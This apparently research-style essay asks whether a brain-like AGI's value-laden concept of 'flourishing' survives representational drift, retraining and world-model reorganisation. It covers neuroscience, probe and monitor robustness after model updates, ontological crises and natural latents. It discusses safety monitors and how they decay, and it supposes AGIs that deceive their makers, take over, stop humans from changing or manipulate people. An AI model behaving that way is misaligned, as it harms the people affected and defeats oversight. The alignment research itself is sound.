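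In another test, the researchers paired one odour with electric shocks in a single session. The mice kept trying to escape that odour, yet its code turned by 1.2 degrees a day, about as fast as the codes for neutral odours. If an AGI's network behaved like this, giving flourishing a high value would not stop its code from turning. Frequent experience might slow the turning, and an AGI that pursued flourishing would think about it often. The codes for odours that the mice smelled every day turned by only 0.4 degrees a day, but they turned as fast as the others once the daily exposure stopped.

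Neural responses are more stable in some parts of the brain. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports relatively stable responses over six months in the olfactory bulb, which sends signals to the olfactory cortex. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) cites recordings from the visual cortex in which responses to simple moving stripes lasted for weeks, while responses to natural films changed considerably. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that areas close to the senses or muscles need stability, while areas that form learned associations need flexibility. A concept as abstract as flourishing would probably depend on the flexible areas.

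### How can behaviour survive drift?

*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the maze recordings from four of the mice, using weighted sums of neural activity to estimate a mouse's position, speed and heading. Weights fitted to one day's recordings worked less well on other days. A single set of weights fitted to all the days together was still useful, though less accurate than weights fitted separately to each day. Therefore, only some of the drift affected the weighted sums.

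Small, regular corrections could make up for the rest. Rule and colleagues tested a rule that changes each weight wᵢ according to the latest error and the activity hᵢ of that neuron:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η × (correct answer − estimate) × hᵢ

Here η sets the size of each correction. In one mouse over 12 days, changing the weights by about 10% a day kept the error within 3% of the error from weights fitted to all the days. In simulations with purely random drift, the weights had to change by 93% a day to keep up, so the real drift was evidently more orderly.

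The rule works only if a correct answer is available. Rule and colleagues suggest that brain circuits constantly receive error signals from the outside world and from one another. In Byrnes's 2023 plan, no reward specifies how attractive the AGI should find flourishing, so nothing would correct its value function as the code changed.

The mice that feared an odour are harder to explain, because they stayed afraid after the shocks ended even though the olfactory cortex's code for the odour kept changing. Schoonover and colleagues question whether the olfactory cortex is where the brain finally identifies odours. The fear might depend on a more stable code elsewhere in the brain. If so, engineers would want to attach value to the AGI's most stable representation of flourishing.

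### Following a concept through a language model's training

Researchers use crosscoders to follow concepts through training. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns from several saved versions of a network at once. Each feature has one level of activity shared by all the versions and a separate direction in each, so researchers can see how the direction changes across versions.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 32 versions of the Pythia language models, saved at different points in a training run of 143,000 steps. Around step 1,000, most features turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. They then turned much more slowly, and their final directions still clearly resembled those just after step 1,000. Most features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the saved versions.

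More complex features tended to form later, though the correlation was only moderate (0.31). Engineers who waited for a concept of flourishing to form would probably avoid the early upheaval, but slower changes would continue. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found that the accuracy of the model OLMo-1B on a grammar test mostly levelled off after training on 33 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while its internal activity kept changing up to 3 trillion.

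They also measured how much each feature contributed to correct grammar at three points in Pythia's training. A feature that detected "man" made 52% of its total contribution at the first point, 1% at the second and 46% at the third. Engineers who looked for this concept only at the second point could have concluded that the network had lost it.

The part of a network that reads a concept can change as well. In *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an early version of Pythia processed the words "The keys to the cabinet" and preferred to continue with "is". When the researchers combined the same internal activity with the output weights of the finished model, the preferred word was "are". The early network already contained the information that the subject was plural, but its output weights didn't yet use it. The change in a score has three parts:

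change in score = (change in activity × old weights) + (old activity × change in weights) + (change in activity × change in weights)

Engineers who saw the AGI's score for flourishing fall would need to check whether the code for that concept had moved and whether the value function had changed. They would have to find the concept again in the first case and repair the value in the second.

### Do detectors survive further training?

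A detector can still work after a large rotation of the network's internal representations. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four language models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. One successor had been trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, and the other to follow instructions.

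The direction separating harmful from harmless requests turned by 17 to 35 degrees. On the original type of test, the probes' ranking score (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect) changed by −0.011 to +0.027. Judging by the cosine of the angle, the probes would keep 82–86% of the separation between the two groups in the models trained on written reasoning. They kept 88–98%, perhaps because part of the turn was in directions that the probes ignored.

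However, the ranking scores did not reflect an increase in false positives. On a second test, the original probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The same probes flagged 38–68% in the successors trained on written reasoning. A probe can still rank examples well even if all its scores have risen. This matters for a value function because a general rise in the flourishing score would make ordinary plans look better than they are.

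Other detectors are more fragile. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of probe on two models after various updates. Storing the models' weights less precisely rarely caused a problem, but retraining with LoRA lowered the ranking score by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. In 14% of cases the score ended up below 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable. The results also depended on what the probe detected:

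| What the probe detects | Typical score before updates | Fell by at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21% | 4% |
| Requests a model should refuse | 0.99 | 8% | 0% |

These rates cover all the updates, including the mild ones. The most durable probe used the same set of prompts as Tsatsos's main test, so the two studies are more consistent than they first appear. Duan suggests that detecting personal information depends on fine details that retraining easily displaces, while broader concepts withstand retraining better. Flourishing is a broad concept, but nobody has tested a probe for it this way.

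Detectors can also keep working after further ordinary training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes a probe that predicts a model's success on benchmark questions. A probe trained on the version of OLMo saved at 200,000 steps had a ranking score of 0.764 on that version and 0.763 on the version saved at 800,000 steps.

An AGI that learned for years might change more than any of these models. The amount of change also depends on the type of learning. Tsatsos found that models trained only by reinforcement learning had almost the same internal activity as before, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after training on written reasoning. A brain-like AGI's world model would keep learning by prediction, which is closer to training on written reasoning.

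### Repeating the original search

The most direct method is to show the changed system the original labelled clips and recalculate the concept's direction. For his 2022 version, Byrnes suggested that the AGI might occasionally have to go back to labelled videos to keep its Thought Assessors up to date.

In Duan's experiments, retraining the probes typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. The information was still in the network, but the probes' old weights no longer matched it. Refitting can work even after the network has been trained against a detector. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that new probes separated harmful from harmless text almost as well as in the original model.

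Engineers would have to keep the clips and briefly interrupt the system. The labels could also become outdated. Suppose a clip of a busy mining town is labelled "flourishing", and the AGI later learns that the dust was making the townspeople ill. The clip would then activate its concept of illness alongside or instead of flourishing. If many clips had similar problems, the new direction would shift towards "looks prosperous". Engineers would need to review the labels as the AGI learned more, but it might know things about the clips that they didn't.

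The AGI might also recognise the clips. If it recognised clips that show flourishing as often as clips that don't, the subtraction would cancel most of the resulting activity. The subtraction would not help if the AGI thought about something else to keep engineers from adjusting its values.

### Matching responses to fixed test cases

Engineers could instead store a fixed set of clips and record how strongly each one activates the concept. After further learning, they would search the network for the feature whose responses to those clips best match the recorded ones. For example, if the old feature responded strongly to clips 3, 18 and 40 and weakly to the rest, they would look for a new feature that did the same. This requires no new labels, but requires a list of candidate features.

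Making a new list each time with a separate autoencoder is unreliable because, as He and colleagues point out, autoencoders trained from different random starts learn partly different features. A feature in one list may therefore have no counterpart in the next. A crosscoder avoids this by learning from all the saved versions of the network together. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses one to follow features as a network learns a series of tasks. But engineers would have to store those versions and extend the crosscoder whenever they added another. Ge and colleagues also found rare cases in which a crosscoder split one very active feature into several with slightly different responses.

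A related method describes each thought by its similarity to a fixed set of "anchor" examples. If the representations of all thoughts rotate together, these similarities stay the same, so a detector that uses them still works. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports moving such a detector from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one. On a set of exam questions, it scored 94.8 out of 100, compared with 96.0 for a detector trained on the larger model. Moving a detector from the larger model to the smaller one gave results near chance. The first result suggests that a detector can sometimes remain useful when a network becomes much more capable.

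This method fails if the similarities change. Schoonover and colleagues found that in mice, the relationships between the codes for very different odours were not preserved. Similarities may also be too weak to show which example is which. When researchers hid the identities of the anchors in the language models, they could match 20.7% correctly from distances alone. That is far better than the 0.16% expected by chance, but it would be a poor basis for choosing what an AGI should value.

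### Fitting a rotation

Engineers could also calculate how the code as a whole has moved. They would show the same unlabelled clips to the current AGI and a saved copy, then find the rotation Q that best turns the new activity back into the old:

minimise Σ ‖Q h_new − h_old‖²

The old detector would then take Q h_new as input instead of h_new. In the two-unit example, Q would turn (0.5, 0.87) back to (1, 0), restoring the score of 1.

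Duan used a similar alignment map, fitted without labels. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair. The map repaired all 111 by his standard, which was to recover at least half the lost performance or bring the score above 0.70. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of examples made performance worse, so the correct pairing was necessary.

A rotation can fit well overall and still fit one concept poorly. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) makes a similar point in its subtitle, "Better Alignment Does Not Mean Better Probe Transfer". This may be because the fit depends most on whatever varies most across the clips. If only one clip in a thousand involved flourishing, a rotation could match the other 999 almost perfectly and still misplace flourishing. The paper reports that transfer improved when the unlabelled text came from the same subject areas as the detector's task. Engineers should therefore include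 many clips of human life, good and bad, even if they don't label them.

A rotation also can't describe every change. It preserves all lengths and angles, while learning can stretch some distinctions and add others.

### Updating the detector continually

If engineers updated the detector often enough, the code would change only slightly between updates. They could supply new labels each time, which would take a lot of work, or use yesterday's detector to label today's thoughts and train today's detector on those labels. The second method would take less work, but errors could accumulate.

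*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) gives an idea of the size of one such error. It split the examples of each concept in half and estimated a direction from each half. The two estimates had a cosine of 0.970, an angle of about 14 degrees. If every update introduced an error of this size in a new random direction, the cosine with the correct direction would be about 0.97ⁿ after n updates. It would fall to 0.74 after 10 updates and 0.50 after 23, so the detector would have lost half its signal even though each update looked accurate.

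Larger sets of examples would reduce each error. Engineers could also regularly go back to the original clips, which would stop errors from building up but bring back the problem of outdated labels. Fitting one detector to several past versions at once helped Rule and colleagues, but a similar approach did not improve the odour classifier used by Schoonover and colleagues.

### What counts as the same concept?

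All these methods need a criterion for "the same concept", and the old cases may not provide one. Suppose engineers have 390 labelled clips and a network with 4,096 units. The scores on those clips can fix at most 390 of the detector's 4,096 degrees of freedom, so there are at least 3,706 independent ways to change the detector without changing its score on any clip. Most of these changes would be meaningless, but some could turn a detector of flourishing into a detector of something that merely accompanied flourishing in the clips.

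Tsatsos's probes show how this can happen. They were trained on examples in which alarming words appeared in both harmful and harmless requests, and they separated harmful requests from harmless ones well. On requests from another source, however, they responded partly to whether a request sounded harmful. Being harmful and sounding harmful had overlapped enough in the training examples for a probe to mix them.

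Engineers searching for the concept of flourishing might at first choose correctly between "people are flourishing" and "a person watching this would call it flourishing", but they would have to choose again after every major change in the network. If each choice had an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance of getting 50 in a row right would be about 61%.

New test cases could distinguish between the two candidates, but somebody would have to decide which answers preserved the original concept. Engineers could run the cases through the saved copy and record how strongly they activated the old concept. This works for situations the copy can represent. If a case involves a technology or way of life that the copy never learned about, the activation may have little to do with what flourishing meant.

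## What happens when the concept splits or the world model is reorganised?

Even if engineers find the right pattern in the changed network, the AGI's new world model may no longer divide the world into the categories used to define its goal. A model's ontology is the set of things and categories it uses. An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal is stated in one ontology and it comes to use another.

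Peter de Blanc described the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms, so it can't work out how good any outcome is. Programmers could avoid this by making the agent pursue a reward signal, since the possible signals stay the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the agent might manipulate the signal.

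### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc's method keeps the old goal and translates the states of the new model into states of the old one. Let U(t) be the score that the goal gives to an old state t. Let φ(t | s) be the probability that a new state s corresponds to t. The agent can then score s by adding up over all the old states:

U_new(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) × U(t)

The difficulty lies in choosing φ. De Blanc considers models with a limited number of hidden states. Each model has a table T for every action x, which gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a table A, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. He also defines a translation ψ from the old model to the new one. The two translations should satisfy these conditions as closely as possible:

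ψ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ T₁ˣ ψ ≈ T₀ˣ

A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ ψ ≈ A₀

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. In the first condition, read from right to left, the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what action x will do, and translates the prediction back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The conditions on the second line require a state and its translation to produce the same observations. A program measures the mismatches with the KL divergence and adjusts φ and ψ to reduce their total.

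De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, but it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran his program ten times from random starting points and kept the best translation:

| New square | Matching old square | Score if the goal is the right end | Score if the goal had been the third square |
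|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc didn't consider the goal in the last column, but its scores follow from his translation. In the old corridor, the third square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, those descriptions fit different squares. Under the translation, the square next to the right end scores higher, even if the programmers meant the distance from the left. The agent couldn't tell which they meant from the structure of the two models.

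De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. His program also found several different translations that no small change could improve, so the result can depend on where the search starts. He left open what to do if the agent's sensors change or the models are continuous. The method would be even harder to apply to a brain-like AGI, because its world model would be a vast web of overlapping concepts with no list of states to translate.

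### A diamond-maximiser with outdated physics

A more precise goal doesn't remove the problem. *Ontology identification*, a tutorial from the reference site Arbital, describes a hypothetical agent with unlimited computing power, built to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define, since it consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four others.

Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about atomic nuclei. They build an agent that can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, and its model represents every carbon atom as an object of type 6. The goal counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of the same type.

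The agent then carries out experiments whose results depend on nuclei and quantum physics. Its programmers would like it to conclude that a carbon atom is an atom whose nucleus has six protons. But it can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, so its simplest explanation would probably be that a gigantic computer in such a universe is simulating a quantum universe and sending the results to the agent's camera. The agent would try to make diamond in the universe outside that computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do in ours.

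Letting the agent consider quantum universes wouldn't help if its goal still counted type-6 objects, because it would find none there. Suppose the agent gives an atomic universe a probability p, and action a would produce D(a) diamonds in it. The expected score is:

p × D(a) + (1 − p) × 0

Only D(a) depends on the action, so even if p were one in a billion, the agent would choose as if it were certain that the universe was atomic. It would ignore the effects of its actions on the universe it almost certainly lived in.

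The programmers could rewrite the goal to count nuclei with six protons, but they would then have to decide about neutrons. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 nuclei have eight. The tutorial compares deciding whether a carbon-14 diamond counts to deciding whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning something we should care about as we care about people. Someone who had met only humans and rocks could easily sort everything into persons and non-persons. Chimpanzees have some of the mental abilities of humans and lack others, so discovering them raises a question about values that no further facts about chimpanzees can settle.

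A brain-like AGI would probably cope with a discovery in physics better than the diamond-maximiser would. Its concept of diamond would include hardness, sparkle and engagement rings as well as atoms. These associations would survive the discovery of the nucleus, just as people who learn about quarks can still recognise a table. Flourishing is more like personhood than like diamond, because new cases can have some of its usual features without the others.

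### How a loose concept comes apart

A concept such as flourishing works well when the things associated with it usually occur together. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes expects the concept to stop picking out a coherent group of cases as the AGI learns more and the world changes. The AGI would then decide "somehow or other" what it cares about, and his plan gives engineers no control over that decision. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls extending a concept to such cases "concept extrapolation".

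Uploaded minds are an example. These are hypothetical people whose minds run on computers after someone has scanned their brains. Suppose the AGI's concept of flourishing combines two things: E, how much people enjoy their lives and relationships, and B, how far they have healthy human bodies. The concept detector might calculate:

score = a × E + (1 − a) × B

Here a is the importance of enjoyment relative to bodies. With invented numbers, two versions of the concept would give these scores:

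| Situation | E | B | Score if a = 0.8 | Score if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thriving town | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A town in a famine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A happy community of uploaded minds | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Healthy people kept permanently unconscious | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The two ordinary towns get the same scores whatever the value of a, so engineers could never work out a from labelled clips of such towns. Two AGIs with different values of a could pass every test the engineers gave them and still make opposite choices between uploading people and keeping them unconscious.

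A split concept could also lead the AGI to stop people from changing, an outcome Byrnes fears. He accepts that the AGI might prevent humans from becoming transhumans, people greatly altered by technology, because their lives would match "human flourishing" poorly. In the example above, if people replace parts of their bodies in ten stages, each lowering B by 0.1, and a is 0.8, then each stage lowers the score by 0.02. The AGI would oppose a stage unless it raised E by more than 0.025. It would oppose any stage for people who already enjoyed their lives as much as the scale allows, because their E could not rise to offset the loss.

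More familiar concepts, such as helpfulness, can also split. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes gives the example of persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to abandon their faith. For an AGI that valued being helpful, this might fit some of its associations with the word, such as relieving unhappiness, but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want for themselves.

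In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on artificial documents about a "Model Spec", a description of how a model should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents had discussed different specifications. Engineers might therefore be able to influence how an AGI's concept extends by choosing what it reads before they edit its values.

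That influence may not reach far. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results for a similar method. Training a model on aligned or misaligned documents affected its alignment scores in tests similar to the training material, but the effect shrank as the tests became less similar. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the two kinds of document led to similar scores. An uploaded community would differ from an AGI's training much more than those tests differed from the model's.

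### What would the AGI want afterwards?

A person who met one of these cases would think about it longer, and Byrnes argues that their social instincts would react afresh to each aspect they considered. An AGI built to his 2023 plan would have no such instincts. He suggests several things that could happen instead, depending on the exact code.

The AGI might form an almost arbitrary preference. In the example of the uploaded minds, that preference would depend on the value of *a* that the AGI happened to have learned. Or the AGI might dislike every option and do nothing until a less hesitant system outcompeted it.

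The AGI might also stop using its old concept and develop new ones, which would start with no value. Under Byrnes's weighted average, this could make the AGI indifferent to people. Suppose flourishing has a value of 10 and gets 40% of the attention in a thought about helping a community. If everything else in the thought is neutral, the thought scores 4. The AGI later learns to describe the same community with dozens of new concepts, all with a value of 0, and flourishing now gets 5% of the attention. The thought now scores 0.5. Setting a minimum value for flourishing wouldn't prevent this, because its value is still 10.

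Something similar can happen to people. *Ontology identification* describes someone who learns that everything is made of atoms and concludes that love and free will have no place in the universe. Their emotions respond to people and landscapes, not to a description of atoms. But they still feel those emotions when they meet a friend. The AGI would have nothing comparable to draw its attention back to flourishing.

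### Does "flourishing" extend as well as it seems to?

Byrnes thinks the word "flourishing" only seems easy to extend correctly to new cases, because people use their own moral reactions to decide where it applies. This apparent ease may make it hard to believe that an intelligent system would make serious mistakes about flourishing. Many words partly mean "good" or "bad". For example, people might call themselves firm and describe someone equally unyielding as obstinate. "Flourishing" is largely a word for "good". When someone asks whether a community of uploaded minds would be flourishing, people picture the community from various angles, notice how they feel about it, and say yes if it seems good.

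The AGI would have learned how people used the word in the past, but it would not have the reactions that guide them in new cases. Byrnes therefore expects it to make mistakes that would seem surprisingly blatant to us. Giving it those reactions would mean building in human-like social and moral instincts, which is a different plan.

This argument removes one reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that the AGI's concept would extend badly. An AGI that understood people well might accurately predict what they would say about uploaded minds. But this prediction would guide its plans only if it were part of the concept that engineers had attached reward to, and that would bring back the confusion between flourishing and what people would call flourishing.

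### Do current models already judge strange cases well?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more optimistic. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), he argues that a system's ability to judge outcomes should extend further than its ability to bring them about. If so, an AGI's understanding of what people value would keep up with its growing power.

One of Millidge's reasons is that developers can usually make a language model score responses by adding only a small component, sometimes a single layer. Language models also learn a lot about human values from ordinary text, because people discuss them so often, and Millidge thinks the models' ethical judgements are not obviously worse than people's. Similarly, children know what they want long before they can get it.

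He also compares judging with checking a mathematical proof, which is generally easier than finding one. The comparison works less well when a concept has split, because mathematicians agree on what makes a proof valid, while people have no agreed rules for deciding whether uploaded minds flourish.

Millidge also argues that few human problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones. Slavery is a serious counterexample. A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay points out that hardly anyone objected to it for most of history, although many people saw the suffering it caused every day.

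Millidge acknowledges that a planner could exploit a reward model's errors if it optimised against the model directly, and that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the part of an agent that acts without planning. His argument mainly supports the claim that the AGI would have a good concept of flourishing. Byrnes's plan requires that, but it also requires the AGI to keep using the concept to choose its plans.

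Byrnes expected readers to object that language models can already say whether a strange science-fiction scenario is an example of flourishing. He replied that such scenarios aren't really new to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. For a truly new case, he suggested imagining how the present-day world would look to an ancient Egyptian.

The commenter who raised slavery doubted that people can handle such cases either. An ancient Egyptian would probably disapprove of modern morality, if only because we no longer worship the sun god Ra. The Egyptian might agree with us after enough thought, but the commenter noted that "of course we would say that". On this view, it is unfair to expect an AGI to find the right answer when humans have no reliable method for doing so. But each generation can revise the human answers, whereas a very powerful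 AGI might act on its first answer before anyone could object.

The same commenter thought an AGI might work through unfamiliar cases much as people do. Anthropic's Claude Opus models could already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar situations, using moral intuitions from human writing and later training. The commenter also thought people learn much of their morality from culture. Under utilitarianism, for instance, people should care equally about everyone's welfare, an idea very few people had considered before the eighteenth century.

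Byrnes agreed that current language models were "basically fine", mainly because they imitate human text, but he doesn't expect brain-like AGI to learn that way. Even if developers keep using imitation, he expects reinforcement learning to increasingly shape how models behave. He also argued that people absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to. For example, utilitarians draw on innate compassion, but nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves. Still, the comment made him suspect he was "kinda wrong" about the illusion, and he said he might write more about it.

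The 2023 plan falls between these positions. The AGI's concept would come partly from human language, including what people have written about strange cases, so it might extend to such cases better than Byrnes's argument implies. But a language model that imitates people can take into account every consideration they mention, whereas the AGI would have given one concept an extremely high value, and the rest of its moral knowledge would matter only as far as it affected that concept.

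### Natural abstractions

The main hope is that flourishing might be one of Wentworth's natural abstractions, which would remain useful however a system described the world. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee a concept can be translated between two models.

They treat a concept as a latent variable, something that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Let X₁ and X₂ be observations of two parts of the world, and let Λ be the latent variable. It is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

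- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)
- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that once we know Λ, observing one part of the world gives us no further information about the other. Redundancy means that we can work out Λ from either part alone. The temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container nearly meets both conditions. We can measure it from any moderately large portion of the gas, and once we know it, knowing the exact motions of the molecules in one portion gives us almost no information about those in a distant portion.

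The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may use different latent variables. Each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be sure her latent can be calculated from Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant.

One direction of the proof is fairly intuitive. Bob's latent must contain anything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given his latent. Alice's latent can be worked out from either variable, so the two have it in common and Bob's latent must contain it. In the other direction, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from each one alone, which is what redundancy requires.

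If Alice stands for the AGI before it reorganises its world model and Bob for the AGI afterwards, the new model would still contain the information needed to calculate any natural latent. De Blanc's method finds the best available translation, which may be poor, whereas this theorem guarantees that an exact translation exists for any natural latent.

The result also holds approximately, so small departures from the conditions cause only small errors in translation. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree. On average, someone who had seen only one batch would have 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's result, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. The theorem implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would have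 at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

Nobody has shown that flourishing is even approximately a natural latent, and some sets of observations have no natural latent. People on one street may be flourishing while those on another street in the same town are not, so the two streets are much less alike than two portions of a gas. The streets also share a language, a climate and a local history, so knowing whether people are flourishing doesn't make observations of the two streets independent. A richer concept might come closer to meeting the conditions for a natural latent, but it might not be the concept that engineers wanted.

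The theorem also assumes that both models make the same predictions about the two observations, but an AGI usually changes its world model because the new one predicts better. The guarantee therefore applies where the old model was already accurate, which probably means ordinary towns rather than uploaded communities. Even where a translation exists, someone has to find it and connect it to the value function.

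### Do different minds form the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell think the evidence already shows a lot of convergence. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have already identified most of the things it could refer to. Researchers have also found many human-interpretable concepts in neural networks. Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues (2024) as evidence that different modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. A concept detector transferred successfully from a small Llama model to one 70 times larger, which is consistent with this convergence, but the reverse transfer failed.

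But these networks all learned from similar records of the same world. The evidence gives some reason to expect that an AGI would form a concept of flourishing like ours, though less reason to expect that it would keep that concept after learning far more than any human knows.

Byrnes raises a further difficulty in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. To decide whether a new technology is good, an AGI has to judge the future world in which people use it, and that world might have different natural abstractions from ours. For example, if uploaded people could copy themselves and merge, "one person" might no longer be a useful way to divide the population. A concept of flourishing that counted thriving individuals would then give no clear result. Byrnes raised this with Wentworth in 2022, but they talked past each other and didn't resolve it.

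Some researchers hope to find a goal precise enough to keep its meaning in any future the AGI could bring about. Byrnes doesn't think this is obviously impossible, but he knows of no such goal that would also be safe and useful.

### When a better model of people dissolves a concept

Greater understanding could break up a concept even if the world stayed the same. Byrnes makes this argument about manipulation in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026). Suppose Bob lies to someone about what a button does, and that person presses it. We trace the action back to Bob's free will and say that he manipulated them. If they press the button because they want to, we trace the action back to their own free will. Byrnes thinks this view treats a free choice as having no earlier cause.

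An AGI that could predict people accurately would know that their choices have causes, including what it says to them. Byrnes argues that the distinction between advising and manipulating people would then become less and less coherent. A person balancing a pile of rocks has no notion of letting the rocks make up their own minds, and he suspects that a very capable AGI would come to see people similarly. This matters for flourishing because most people would count running their own lives as part of it.

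People get by with flawed concepts, so an AGI might too. The moon seems to follow a person who walks at night, which means their intuitive picture puts it at the wrong distance, but they could still plan flights to the moon for a living. Byrnes takes some hope from this but sees a problem with the comparison, because flight planners rely on physics and ignore the intuitive picture. An AGI that planned with an accurate model of people might also ignore the concept to which engineers had attached value.

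One commenter argued that a sound concept of manipulation probably exists, because a capable AGI must have some way for its parts to avoid manipulating one another. A general intelligence solves a large problem by dividing it into smaller ones, and it would achieve very little if the parts working on those smaller problems kept overwriting one another's goals. The commenter admitted that the argument doesn't show what this concept would be.

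Byrnes replied that the brain doesn't contain such separate parts. Someone drying a wet sweater before an evening out still has the evening in mind, so they don't shrink the sweater in a hot dryer. The commenter objected that people often become absorbed in a small task and forget what it was for. If the commenter is right, the AGI would have a natural concept for how its own parts should treat one another, but engineers would still have to get it to apply that concept to people.

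### Would the failure be catastrophic or mild?

Researchers broadly agree that an AGI would fail blatantly if it maximised a flawed reward function. They disagree more about an AGI whose rewarded concept has split. According to Byrnes, some still expect it to deceive its makers, wipe out humanity and fill the universe with something worthless. Others expect it to go wrong gradually, or to make philosophical mistakes that lead to a good future but not the best one. He cites an exchange between Oliver Habryka, who expected egregious failures, and Paul Christiano, who expected less blatant ones.

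Some hope that a desire to be helpful could correct itself. An AGI with that desire might ask what people would want "helpful" to mean in a new situation, and then do that. This would work only if the original concept was good enough to make the AGI ask, and if the concept of "what people would want" didn't also split.

Byrnes leans towards expecting a blatant failure, though he says it depends on the proposal. He gives two reasons. He argues that people overrate how well words like "flourishing" extend, and he believes that most common-sense ideas about what is good rest on confused concepts that would "shatter into dust" as understanding improved. He calls the second reason "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it".

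The example of the unconscious people suggests why the dispute is hard to settle in general. Suppose the AGI adds up everyone's scores and can keep three people healthy but unconscious with the resources needed to support one thriving person. The thriving person scores 1 and the three unconscious people score 3 × (1 − a), which is greater than 1 if a is less than two-thirds. The AGI would leave people awake at a = 0.7 but would prefer to make them all unconscious at a = 0.6. The two concepts are nearly the same and give the same results for every ordinary town, but the one with a = 0.6 leads to catastrophe.

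A gradual failure would be less dangerous if people could still notice it and correct the AGI, but they might notice too late if the AGI also influenced what they thought of the changes. Philosophical errors can also be serious. Byrnes gives "slavery is fine" as an example of one.

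## What should the system do when the concept gives no clear answer?

An AGI whose concept of flourishing had split might still avoid disaster if it noticed that the concept no longer gave a clear answer and responded sensibly. Byrnes treats noticing and responding as separate problems. He is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could watch the AGI's thoughts and detect these edge cases, but he knows of no good answer to what the system should do next.

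### Signs of a doubtful case

Byrnes suggests four signs the program could look for. One is high uncertainty in the output of a Thought Assessor, which can give a range instead of a single number. The flourishing assessor might give 0.9 ± 0.05 for a thriving town and 0.5 ± 0.3 for a community of uploaded minds.

Assessors whose scores normally rise and fall together might also diverge. For example, a plan could score very high for "being helpful" and very low for "things that an ethical human would plausibly do".

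The reward-prediction error, the correction signal in temporal-difference learning, might keep changing sign. Suppose a plan to upload people's minds scores 5 while the AGI attends to how much they would enjoy it, and −3 while it attends to the loss of their bodies. As its attention moves between the two, the error alternates between −8 and +8 (ignoring reward and discounting). Byrnes compares this to feeling torn.

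Finally, the world model might settle into a state that it had considered very improbable, which suggests that the AGI is confused.

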